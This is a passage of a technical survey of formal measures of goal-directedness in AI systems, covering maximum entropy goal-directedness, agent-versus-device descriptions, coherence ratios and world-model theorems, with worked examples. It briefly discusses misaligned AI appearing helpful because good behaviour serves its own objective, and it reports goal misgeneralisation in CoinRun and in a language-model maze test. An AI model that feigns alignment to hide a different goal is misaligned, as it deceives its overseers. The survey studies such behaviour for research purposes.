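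Rajcic and Søgaard object that a MEG of zero can be misleading. When there is no cheese, zero is the highest score any behaviour could get, so they say that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese, not that none is. But if MEG measures evidence, zero is the right answer, because nothing a mouse does in an empty grid could show whether it wants cheese. They also suspect that the result about causal influence might not cover the black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, since the graph could still have an arrow from the movement to the outcome. But MEG is zero there too, because every policy has the same expected utility with or without the arrow.

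The highest possible score is the sum of $\log |\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ over all decisions, and a policy reaches it if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. If several policies are equally good, following one of them is weaker evidence of goal-directedness and scores lower. The maximum also grows with the number of decisions and options. A mouse that makes ten perfect choices can score 6.9, but that doesn't make it ten times as goal-directed as a mouse that chooses once. Comparing raw scores between different environments therefore makes little sense.

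Even something that isn't an agent can get the maximum score. Suppose the rock that blocks the pipe could have had any of ten sizes, and only its actual size keeps the water in. If we treat its size as a decision and a dry floor as its utility, its policy is uniquely optimal and its MEG is $\log 10 = 2.3$, the maximum. MEG rules out the rock, as the adaptation test does, only if the model includes other pipes. For example, if the pipe could have any of ten equally likely widths, each requiring a different size of rock, the rock fits one pipe in ten, no better than a random size would, and scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues leave extending MEG to such interventions for future work.

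### When nobody knows the goal

Often we suspect that a system is pursuing something but don't know what. A content recommender might be trying to change its users' preferences, for instance, though nobody can say in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues handle this by calculating MEG for every utility function in some class and taking the highest score:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U^\Theta}(\pi) = \max_{\mathcal U \in \mathcal U^\Theta} \mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)$$

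The class can consist of all the utility functions that depend on certain target variables $\mathbf T$, and the result is then written $\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathbf T}(\mathbf D)$. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three such functions: one that favours cheese, one that favours no cheese and one that is indifferent. The first two give the 80% mouse a score of 0.19 and the last gives it zero, so the mouse's score for the target is 0.19.

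The target variables should sometimes include things that the system can't affect. Suppose a robot brings people whichever drink they ask for, tea or coffee, and the two requests are equally common. If the target is only the drink, the robot scores zero, because it brings each drink half the time, as a random robot would. If the target also includes the request, a utility function can reward bringing the requested drink, and the robot gets the maximum score of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about any system that takes instructions.

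### Intermediate goals

Suppose a mouse sleeps well 90% of the time after eating cheese and 30% of the time otherwise, and its movements affect its sleep only through the cheese. A mouse that wanted only to sleep well would behave exactly like one that wanted cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Let $\mathbf S$ be a set of variables such that once we know their values, the decisions tell us nothing more about $\mathbf T$. Then

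$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathbf T}(\mathbf D) \leq \mathrm{MEG}_{\mathbf S}(\mathbf D)$$

The proof translates every utility function over $\mathbf T$ into one over $\mathbf S$ by averaging:

$$\mathcal U^{\mathbf S}(\mathbf s) = \sum_{\mathbf t} P(\mathbf T = \mathbf t \mid \mathbf S = \mathbf s)\;\mathcal U^{\mathbf T}(\mathbf t)$$

For the mouse, a utility of 1 for good sleep becomes 0.9 for cheese and 0.3 for no cheese. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so both give the same predictions. For every goal in $\mathbf T$, some goal in $\mathbf S$ predicts behaviour equally well.

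In practice, an observer does not need to look arbitrarily far ahead to detect goal-directedness. A system that is goal-directed towards something next week must be at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow, provided the description of tomorrow's state includes everything through which today's decisions could affect next week.

The result requires all of the influence to pass through $\mathbf S$. The robot's customers are satisfied when they get what they asked for, so the drink lies on the path from the robot's choice to their satisfaction. But the drink alone does not determine their satisfaction, and the robot's goal is to bring different drinks to different people. It therefore scores 0.69 with respect to satisfaction and zero with respect to the drink.

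This result, MacDermott and colleagues' Theorem 4.1, also implies that MEG can't distinguish means from ends. They call the intermediate goals "pseudo-terminal" because a mouse that seeks cheese in order to sleep looks just like one that wants cheese for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues' outcome cut could distinguish the two mice. If cheese no longer affected sleep and the mice had time to learn this, only the one that wanted cheese for its own sake would keep seeking it.

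This matters most when good behaviour is the intermediate goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that AI systems with misaligned objectives may still appear helpful because aligned behaviour is useful to them. A high score for helpfulness would not rule out a misaligned objective.

### Computing the score

MacDermott and colleagues provide algorithms for Markov decision processes. In these, a system repeatedly observes the state of its environment and acts, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The algorithms need to find the most random policy for each level of competence, which they do by a method called soft value iteration. It starts with the last decision and works backwards, giving each action $d_t$ in state $s_t$ the value

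$$Q_{\beta,t}(d_t \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{d'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{\beta,t+1}(d' \mid S_{t+1})\big)\right]$$

For the last decision, only the $U_t$ term remains. The model assigns each action a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$. Where an ordinary planner would use the value of the best next action, the model uses the logarithm of a sum. The sum accounts for mistakes the system may make later, so situations where mistakes do less harm get a higher value.

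Suppose a mouse first chooses between two rooms and then between two doors. The left room has cheese behind both doors, and the right room has cheese behind only one. Cheese is worth 1 and $\beta$ is $\log 4$. The left room has a value of $\log 8 / \log 4 = 1.5$ and the right room $\log 5 / \log 4 = 1.16$, so under the model the mouse goes left with probability 8/13. A perfect planner would be indifferent, because it could get the cheese in either room.

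To find the $\beta$ that best predicts the system, the algorithm repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that improves the prediction. This direction depends on a simple difference:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\mathcal U]$$

The algorithm raises $\beta$ if the real system has a higher expected utility than the model, and lowers it if the real system's is lower. The 80% mouse has an expected utility of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The model's expected utility is 0 at $\beta = 0$ and 0.76 at $\beta = 1$, and it matches the mouse's at $\beta = \log 2$. There is only one maximum, so the search can't get stuck at a wrong value. For a perfect mouse, $\beta$ would grow without limit, but the score still approaches 0.69.

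When the goal is unknown, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with $\beta$. The objective may then have many local maxima, so the algorithm may miss a utility function that predicts the system better than the one it finds. The score of the function it finds is therefore only a lower bound on unknown-utility MEG.

Neither algorithm needs an explicit causal model, but both need a way to run other policies in the environment and measure what happens, so records of the system's own behaviour are not enough. MacDermott and colleagues also expect that the calculation may be intractable in large environments.

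The environment may contain other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard consider two mice that race for the same cheese, where each mouse's best move depends on the other's. Scoring one mouse while treating the other as a fixed part of the environment leaves out any reasoning by the first about how the second will respond. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that models of such mutual reasoning soon become too large to compute.

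### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than its chosen move. It receives 10 points on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. They calculated MEG both for these points and for an unknown utility over squares, which they represented with a small neural network.

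In the first experiment, the system took a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise followed the best policy. The unknown-utility figures are averages over several runs, because each run began with random network weights.

| $\varepsilon$ | MEG for the points | MEG for an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
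| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the behaviour becomes more random, as they should. More surprisingly, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the score for some other utility function is about eleven times the score for the points that the policy was designed to earn. This is probably partly because a few random steps beside a cliff lose the system many points, and the score for the points depends only on how many the system earns. A utility function that the algorithm fits to the behaviour can predict the individual moves much better. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes more generally that such a measure shows that behaviour fits the maximisation of some objective, not that this objective is the agent's own.

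The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four. The ± figures show the variation between runs.

| Goal squares | MEG for the points | MEG for an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG for the points falls as the task becomes easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of pursuing the goal. The score does fall overall, but it rises slightly from three squares to four. One possible cause is that the best $\beta$ for an optimal policy is infinite, so the algorithm only approaches the true score and may have stopped closer to it in some cases than in others. Random starting weights can't explain the rise, since the known-utility calculation doesn't use any.

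The unknown-utility score stays between 32 and 36 because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, even when others would do. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's movements better than the real points do. The first row also shows that the unknown-utility score is only a lower bound. The points are a utility function over squares, so the best score over all such functions must be at least 37.8, but the search found an average of only 34.3.

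Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no behavioural measure can settle how specific a goal is. A tennis player, for example, may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. In CliffWorld, MEG consistently gives a higher score to the more specific description. The system has no preference among the four goal squares, but the search identifies the nearest ones as its goal, because a narrow goal is harder to achieve by accident.

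### Goals made to fit the behaviour

A more serious problem is that we can invent a goal to fit almost any behaviour. For example, we can say the lectern's goal is to stay where it is. If a system always does the same thing in the same situation, it perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those actions.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024), an observer interprets a system as trying to make some success event happen at least once in an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. The paper proves that every policy without randomness is the only best policy for some combination of environment and success event. The proof uses an environment in which the system permanently loses all chance of success as soon as it does anything other than what it actually does. A policy that uses randomness can never be the only best one,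 because whenever it is best, the policies it mixes do equally well.

McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They concede that such a belief would rarely be a useful explanation, and that their framework does not yet include a way to judge which interpretations are better. They suspect the answer lies in the limits of real systems, such as limited memory.

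MEG avoids the trivial result in two ways. It uses the environment the system actually acts in, so the observer can't invent beliefs to suit the behaviour. It also lets the modeller choose target variables that exclude the system's own actions. For example, suppose a mouse starts on a random square of a ring of four and always runs clockwise. A utility function that rewards clockwise steps gives it the maximum score. But if the target is which square the mouse is on, it scores zero, because it spends equal time on every square, just as a mouse moving at random would.

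The alternative is to allow every goal but give less weight to complicated ones. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, which came out of a 2024 fellowship programme, defines the coherence of a policy by comparing two ways of producing it at random. One is to draw a reward function and then pick a policy that is optimal for it. The other is to draw a policy directly. The ratio of the two probabilities is the policy's coherence:

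$$\text{coherence}(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{draw a reward first})}{P(\pi \mid \text{draw a policy directly})}$$

A policy that is optimal only for a few contrived reward functions gets a low score. One version favours simple goals by rewarding only some of the possible moves. Because the ratio is hard to calculate, the post trains a classifier to guess which of the two ways a given policy was produced. If the two ways are equally common and the classifier gives probability $p$ to the first, the coherence is $p/(1-p)$. In small random environments, the best clue was how often the policy stayed in the same state. The post acknowledges that its measure of simplicity is one of many possible measures, so this approach replaces choosing target variables with choosing which goals count as simple.

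MEG may be misleadingly low if the target variables leave out the system's goal, and measuring an outcome in finer detail can also change MEG. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a low score shows a lack of evidence for goals, though the system may still have them.

A language model's actions are the words it writes. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, it is maximally goal-directed towards its own text, whatever the text says, given a flexible enough class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that this score would not be very informative. Measuring goal-directedness towards states instead of actions doesn't help in an ordinary conversation, because the state is the conversation so far, which includes the words the model has just written. The measure has to target something the text brings about, such as whether a program runs or what the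 user does next.

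## Comparing an agent description with a device description

A goal can predict a system's behaviour far better than chance and still explain it poorly. Suppose a toy robot turns right whenever it meets a wall. We could say that it wants to avoid walls, but the turning rule predicts its route just as well without a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) therefore compares goals with rules like this one, rather than with chance. It describes a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. Any system can be described either way, so the paper compares how well each description accounts for the observed behaviour.

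A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, can choose strong moves by reacting only to the current position, without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of weights, but the agent description, "it wants to win at go", is very short. On this account, a frozen network can be a clear case of an agent, although Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test would usually exclude it.

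### Two mixtures and a posterior

The observer does not know in advance which rule or which goal to consider, so Orseau and colleagues average over many of each. If $x$ is the sequence of inputs and $y$ the sequence of actions, the two averages, or mixtures, are

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

Here $d$ is a device, $u$ is a utility function and $\pi_u$ is the behaviour expected of a system that optimises $u$. The weights $w$ show how plausible each candidate is before any observation. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent after the observer has seen its behaviour (the posterior):

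$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

For the general theory, Orseau and colleagues propose weights of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the device or the utility function. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a contrived goal needs much more evidence than a simple one.

These weights create a difficulty, because a device can be any program, including one that contains a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the fixed length of the planner to the description, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But the agent description is not penalised for its planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest lowering the weights of goals to $2^{-2\ell}$, but they give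 no deeper justification for this correction.

The model of an agent allows for mistakes. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the system takes one of the best actions, and otherwise it takes one of the others, all equally likely. A slip that costs a pawn is therefore as likely as one that costs the queen, whereas in MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG, costly mistakes are rarer. The observer averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. If there are $A$ actions, of which exactly one is best each time, and the system takes the best one in $k$ out of $T$ moves, then

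$$\pi_u(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{k}^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{A-1}\right)^{T-k}$$

In their experiments, the device description learns separately how the system responds in each kind of situation. If the system has taken the $A$ actions $T_1, \dots, T_A$ times in one kind of situation, $T$ times in all, that situation contributes the factor

$$\frac{(A-1)!\;T_1!\cdots T_A!}{(T+A-1)!}$$

### How the evidence accumulates

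Suppose a mouse runs through a maze where every junction looks different and has two paths, only one of which leads to the cheese. The mouse takes the correct path every time. Under the agent description, with cheese as the only goal considered, the probability of $T$ such moves is $1/(T+1)$. Under the device description, the response at each new junction has to be learned separately, so the probability of the moves halves with each one.

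| Junctions passed | Agent description | Device description | Ratio | Posterior for agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1.3 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 1/9 | 1/256 | 28 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1/1,024 | 93 | 0.99 |

A mouse that takes two wrong turnings out of ten has a ratio of only 2.1 and a posterior of 0.67.

The result also depends on how many goals the observer considers. With four equally weighted goals, the ratio after ten correct turnings could fall from 93 to about 23. If the observer considered one equally weighted goal for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of turnings, the agent description would give every sequence a probability of 1/1,024 and the ratio would be 1.

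This is relevant to the theorem that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some goal and environment. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether Orseau and colleagues' method can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. The maze calculation suggests that it can do so only if the observer gives some goals more weight than others before looking at the behaviour.

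### Routes through a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a small grid with walls and four balloons of different colours. They moved a triangle along chosen routes and calculated how well each description predicted its moves. The agent description had four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. The device description used only the triangle's last move and what lay directly ahead of it, which still allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The scores are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so lower is better.

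| Route | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as likely under the agent description as under the device description. The slow route to the blue balloon also favours the agent description, despite its wasted steps, because the balloon was hard to reach.

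For the route that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. Without goal switching, the agent description scored 92.1, and the device description would have had the better score.

These results match most people's intuitions, but the experimenters chose both the routes and the goals. "Avoid walls" was not one of the goals, so the wall-following route was very unlikely to be classified as an agent's.

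The random route has a posterior of 0.92 for a device only because the comparison is limited to agents and devices. Guessing uniformly among four actions would score $100 \ln 4 = 138.6$, better than either description. In the lecture *First-principles definitions of agents*, Baltieri (2023) lists incompressible behaviour as an unclear case for this method and asks whether other choices of goals and predictors would change the results.

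### The single choice and the accidental optimum

Kenton and colleagues make two objections. One is that a system with a single two-way choice has so few possible policies that no goal could describe its policy more briefly than "goes left" does. The first row of the maze table shows this, since both descriptions have a probability of 1/2. The probabilities are still equal after ten visits to the *same* junction, at 1/11 each.

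New junctions do help, because one goal covers them all while the device description needs a separate response for each. The objection is right about a single choice but unconvincing for systems observed in many situations. It still applies to a thermostat, because the device description needs only two responses.

Their other objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify a rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent. A calculation with the same formulas confirms this. Suppose the rock could have had any of ten sizes, and only its actual size stops the water. This size has probability 1/2 under the agent description and 1/10 under the device description, so the posterior probability that the rock is an agent is 0.83.

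Watching the same rock in the same pipe makes the error worse. If we treat each day as a new choice of size, the ratio in favour of an agent rises from 5 to about 8,400 after ten days. This is because the device description has ten probabilities to estimate from scratch, while the agent description has only $\varepsilon$. If the devices were rules of the form "always this size, with occasional exceptions", the ratio would be only about 10. Baltieri's question about the choice of predictors therefore matters here.

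As with MEG, observing the rock in different pipes corrects the error. Once the rock has failed to fit nine of ten pipes, the device description is about 460,000 times as likely as the agent description.

However, the variety has to be of the right kind. If only the cheese's location varies, the mouse with the unalterable habit will look more and more like an agent, because only a change in what its steps do would expose the habit. An observer who includes such changes is effectively running the adaptation test and scoring the results with Bayes' rule, but the method does not require them.

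### Policies made from random rewards

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) builds on the coherence ratio from the earlier fellowship post and estimates it with the same kind of classifier. It compares policies that act randomly with policies that are near-optimal for random rewards, which are either dense (on every state or transition) or sparse (on only some). Sparse rewards should require a system to plan further ahead, since it may have to pass through many unrewarded states.

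Xu and Rivera first generated 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions. Simple classifiers could tell optimal policies from random ones, using the same main clue as in the post, but they could not reliably tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

The next experiment used Taxi, a simulated game with 500 states in which a driver picks up and delivers passengers. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and a more elaborate classifier learned to tell them apart. When they tested it on new policies, it classified those trained on the game's own reward, which is fairly sparse, as trained on dense rewards. Its rating stayed about the same when they changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which should have lowered it. The rating did not change even when they replaced every action with another,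 as long as the taxi still stayed put in the same places. They concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays put, and called the Taxi results inconclusive.

They also trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in each solution, and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier using the models' internal activity correctly ranked them by how few tokens they had learned from, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems.

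All the models started from the same weights, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up traces of the fine-tuning process. Learning from one token per solution is also different from pursuing a distant goal. The experiment shows that sparse training leaves a detectable trace in this model, but it includes no independent evidence that the sparsely trained versions were more goal-directed.

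### Internal states read as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, do not compare predictions at all. They ask whether one can consistently read a system's internal states as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the system cannot see the true state and has to infer it from its inputs. Biehl and Virgo assign to each internal state $m$ a probability distribution $\psi(m)$ over the hidden states. The reading is consistent if two conditions hold:

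1. After each input, the belief assigned to the new internal state is the one that Bayes' rule gives.
2. The system's output is the best action for its current belief, $\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$.

They build an example from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that the hidden state is 1. Suppose the number is 0.5. Given the machine's action, the next hidden state is 1 with probability 0.45. The machine then receives an input that has probability 0.9 in hidden state 1 and 0.4 in hidden state 2. Bayes' rule gives

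$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.9}{0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.55 \times 0.4} = 0.648$$

The machine's own update rule, which doesn't mention probabilities, also moves the number from 0.5 to 0.648.

The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct, so a system in an unfamiliar environment can still count as an agent. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' definition, this one does not depend on how the system was made. But it is so easy to satisfy that even a rock meets both conditions. A rock has one internal state and one output, and we can invent a problem with one hidden state in which that output is best.

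### What each measure takes as the alternative

MEG compares the hypothesis that a system has a goal with the hypothesis that it acts uniformly at random, so ten correct turns at the same junction are strong evidence of a goal. Orseau and colleagues instead compare an agent description with a device description. The same ten turns are then no evidence either way, because a simple habit explains them as well as a goal does. A high MEG therefore does not rule out a short mechanical explanation.

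When Xu and Rivera compare policies for random rewards with random policies, their rival hypothesis is again close to uniform chance. They describe it as a rough approximation of the device mixture, but it gives a simple rule no more weight than a complicated one. When they compare sparse rewards with dense ones, the rival hypothesis is a random reward. Under both hypotheses, the policy then optimises some reward, and the ratio measures only how sparse that reward is. Biehl and Virgo use no rival hypothesis, so they have no way to prefer a simpler account of the rock.

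## What behaviour in changed environments reveals about goals and beliefs

A goal can predict an agent's behaviour perfectly in one environment and fail to predict it in another. Suppose the cheese is always on the right. One mouse always goes right without looking, and another goes wherever it sees the cheese. Both get the cheese every time, so both have a MEG of 0.69 towards cheese, the maximum for a single choice between two options. If someone then places the cheese at random, the first mouse gets it only half the time and its score drops to 0, while the second mouse keeps its 0.69. If the observer instead tests for the goal of reaching the right-hand square, the first mouse keeps its 0.69 and the second mouse's score drops to 0.

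| Mouse and suspected goal | Cheese always on the right | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right; cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Follows the cheese; cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right; right-hand square | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Follows the cheese; right-hand square | 0.69 | 0 |

All four scores in the first environment are the same, so watching the mice there, however long, would not show what each one wants. A few exceptions to the usual pattern hardly help. If the cheese is on the right 99% of the time, the mouse that always goes right still scores 0.64 towards cheese. The mice would be similarly hard to tell apart in training, because ignoring the cheese reduces the reward by only 1%.

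MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations a system meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different places. The researchers suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour only because they happen to coincide with the true goal.

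### The network that ran past the coin

Trained networks can behave like the mouse that always goes right. The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it, the network still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the network kept its skills in the new environment but used them to pursue the wrong goal. This happened less often when some training levels had the coin in a random place.

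*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* later tested a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in small mazes where it had to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, the model no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. This is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than the CoinRun result, because the model still reached the goal square, as instructed, 98.9% of the time.

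### Reading beliefs from the point where a choice switches

Changing the environment can also reveal what a system believes. Suppose a gardener decides every evening whether to cover some seedlings in a greenhouse. Covering them lowers utility by 1 unit, and frost lowers it by 4 units if they are uncovered. The gardener should therefore cover them whenever the chance of frost is above one quarter.

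An observer who knows these costs wants to find out how likely the gardener thinks frost is when the heater is off. The observer announces a lottery. With probability $q$, the heater will be off tonight. Otherwise, someone will bring in enough extra heating to rule out frost. When $q$ is small, the gardener leaves the seedlings uncovered, and when $q$ is large, the gardener covers them. If the switch comes at $q = 5/12$, the total chance of frost at that point must be one quarter:

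$$\tfrac{5}{12} \times P(\text{frost} \mid do(\text{heater off})) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The gardener therefore thinks frost has a probability of 0.6 when the heater is off. The observer can repeat the lottery with the heater on. If the switch now comes at $q = 5/6$, the gardener's estimate is 0.3. The two estimates differ, so the gardener must think the heater affects frost. The observer can also leave the heater alone and find the gardener's overall estimate. If this is 0.42, the gardener must expect the heater to be off on 40% of nights, because $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.42$.

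Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use this method to prove a general theorem. Let $\Delta_1$ be the advantage of one option over another under the change the observer is interested in. Let $\Delta_2$ be its advantage under a second change, which makes the other option better and whose outcome the observer already knows. In a lottery between the two changes, the agent is indifferent at the probability $q^*$ for which

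$$q^* \Delta_1 + (1 - q^*)\,\Delta_2 = 0$$

The observer calculates $\Delta_2$ from the utility function, infers $q^*$ from the agent's behaviour and solves for $\Delta_1$. By repeating this for many changes, the observer can recover the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the agent's utility, including variables that the agent never sees. The observer needs to watch only one decision to do this.

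The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The observer knows the utility function and which variables the environment contains. These variables include any common causes of the others.
- The decision does not affect any environment variable that in turn affects the utility. The gardener meets this condition, because covering the seedlings does not change whether frost forms. The mouse on the ice does not, because its choice affects its position, which affects whether it eats. Most tasks in control and reinforcement learning break the condition too.
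- No single policy is best in every environment. If one were, the agent could ignore the environment altogether.
- The agent knows which change has occurred and responds optimally to a very large set of changes. These include fixing a variable, altering its values by a rule that ignores the other variables, hiding some of the agent's inputs, and any lottery over such changes.

The theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require finely tuned numbers, for example so that a variable changes how much the payoff varies but never its average. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to decisions that do, since they made this restriction mainly to simplify the proofs, but they have not proved this.

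Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version for agents with limited regret. Suppose the gardener may lose up to 0.1 units a night compared with the best choice. The switch could then come anywhere between $q = 0.375$ and $q = 0.458$, and the observer would estimate the chance of frost with the heater off at between 0.55 and 0.67. When the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. The observer may also miss weak causal links. If the heater changed the chance of frost only from 0.60 to 0.58, this gardener's behaviour would not reveal the heater's effect.

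They also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out policies with low regret. Knowing how to act well under all these changes is therefore equivalent to having a causal model, in that each can be worked out from the other. The agent doesn't have to consult anything like a model. A complete table with an entry for every announced change would also satisfy the theorem, and one could work out the causal model from it.

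The theorem also applies to agents that retrain in each new environment, but then much of the information may come from the new training data. Richens and Everitt therefore focus on agents that receive only a description of the change. If a network with fixed weights does well with only this description, the information must already have been in the network or the description.

An observer could also infer beliefs from a gardener who perversely chose the worse option every night, because this gardener would switch at the same value of $q$ as one who chose the better option. The clockwork mouse's direction depends on a decimal digit, so its behaviour would reveal nothing about its chances of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues' adaptation definition counts all three as agents, so adapting does not by itself show that a system has accurate information about its environment.

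### Changing the goal instead of the environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) get a similar result in *General agents contain world models* by keeping the environment the same and giving the agent different goals. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of subgoals, such as reaching one square and then another, or a choice between several such series. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest series. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success has to be at least $1 - \delta$ times the highest achievable probability.

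An observer can extract information from such an agent by watching its choices. Suppose a robot slips on a quarter of its steps on ice. The observer asks it to press a green or a red button and then take 20 steps from the same square, returning there after each one. If the robot presses green, it succeeds by slipping at most $k$ times, and if it presses red, by slipping more than $k$ times. The chance of at most 4 slips is 0.41, so the robot should press red for $k = 4$. For $k = 5$ it should press green, because the chance of at most 5 slips is 0.62. The observer sees the robot switch from red to green at $k = 5$ and estimates the chance of slipping at $5/20 = 0.25$.

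Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate every transition probability $P$ in this way, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each of the robot's 20 steps counts as two subgoals, one for taking the step and one for its result, and pressing the button counts as one more, so the depth is 41. If the robot is optimal, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.097. To reduce this to 0.01, the robot would have to handle goals of depth 3,751. A robot only a tenth as successful as the best possible one would need about ten times the depth for the same accuracy. Rare events are harder to learn about. For an event with probability 0.001, the bound at depth 41 is 0.007, seven times the probability, so the robot may know almost nothing about it.

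The result does not cover agents whose goals concern only the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour by such an agent can leave every transition probability undetermined.

A test of the method used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could handle deeper goals. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the average regret stayed within 0.04. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and fully visible to the agents.

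*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. An agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best chance of success, and its choice would reveal nothing.

The extended theorem also covers agents that cannot see which state they are in. Because there is no time limit, the robot could wander at random in the dark and eventually take the 20 steps. Choosing the button is the only part of the task that would require it to know how slippery the ice is. Cifuentes points out that such an agent could achieve its goal without knowing it had done so. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, an agent that observed nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. A penalty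 for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

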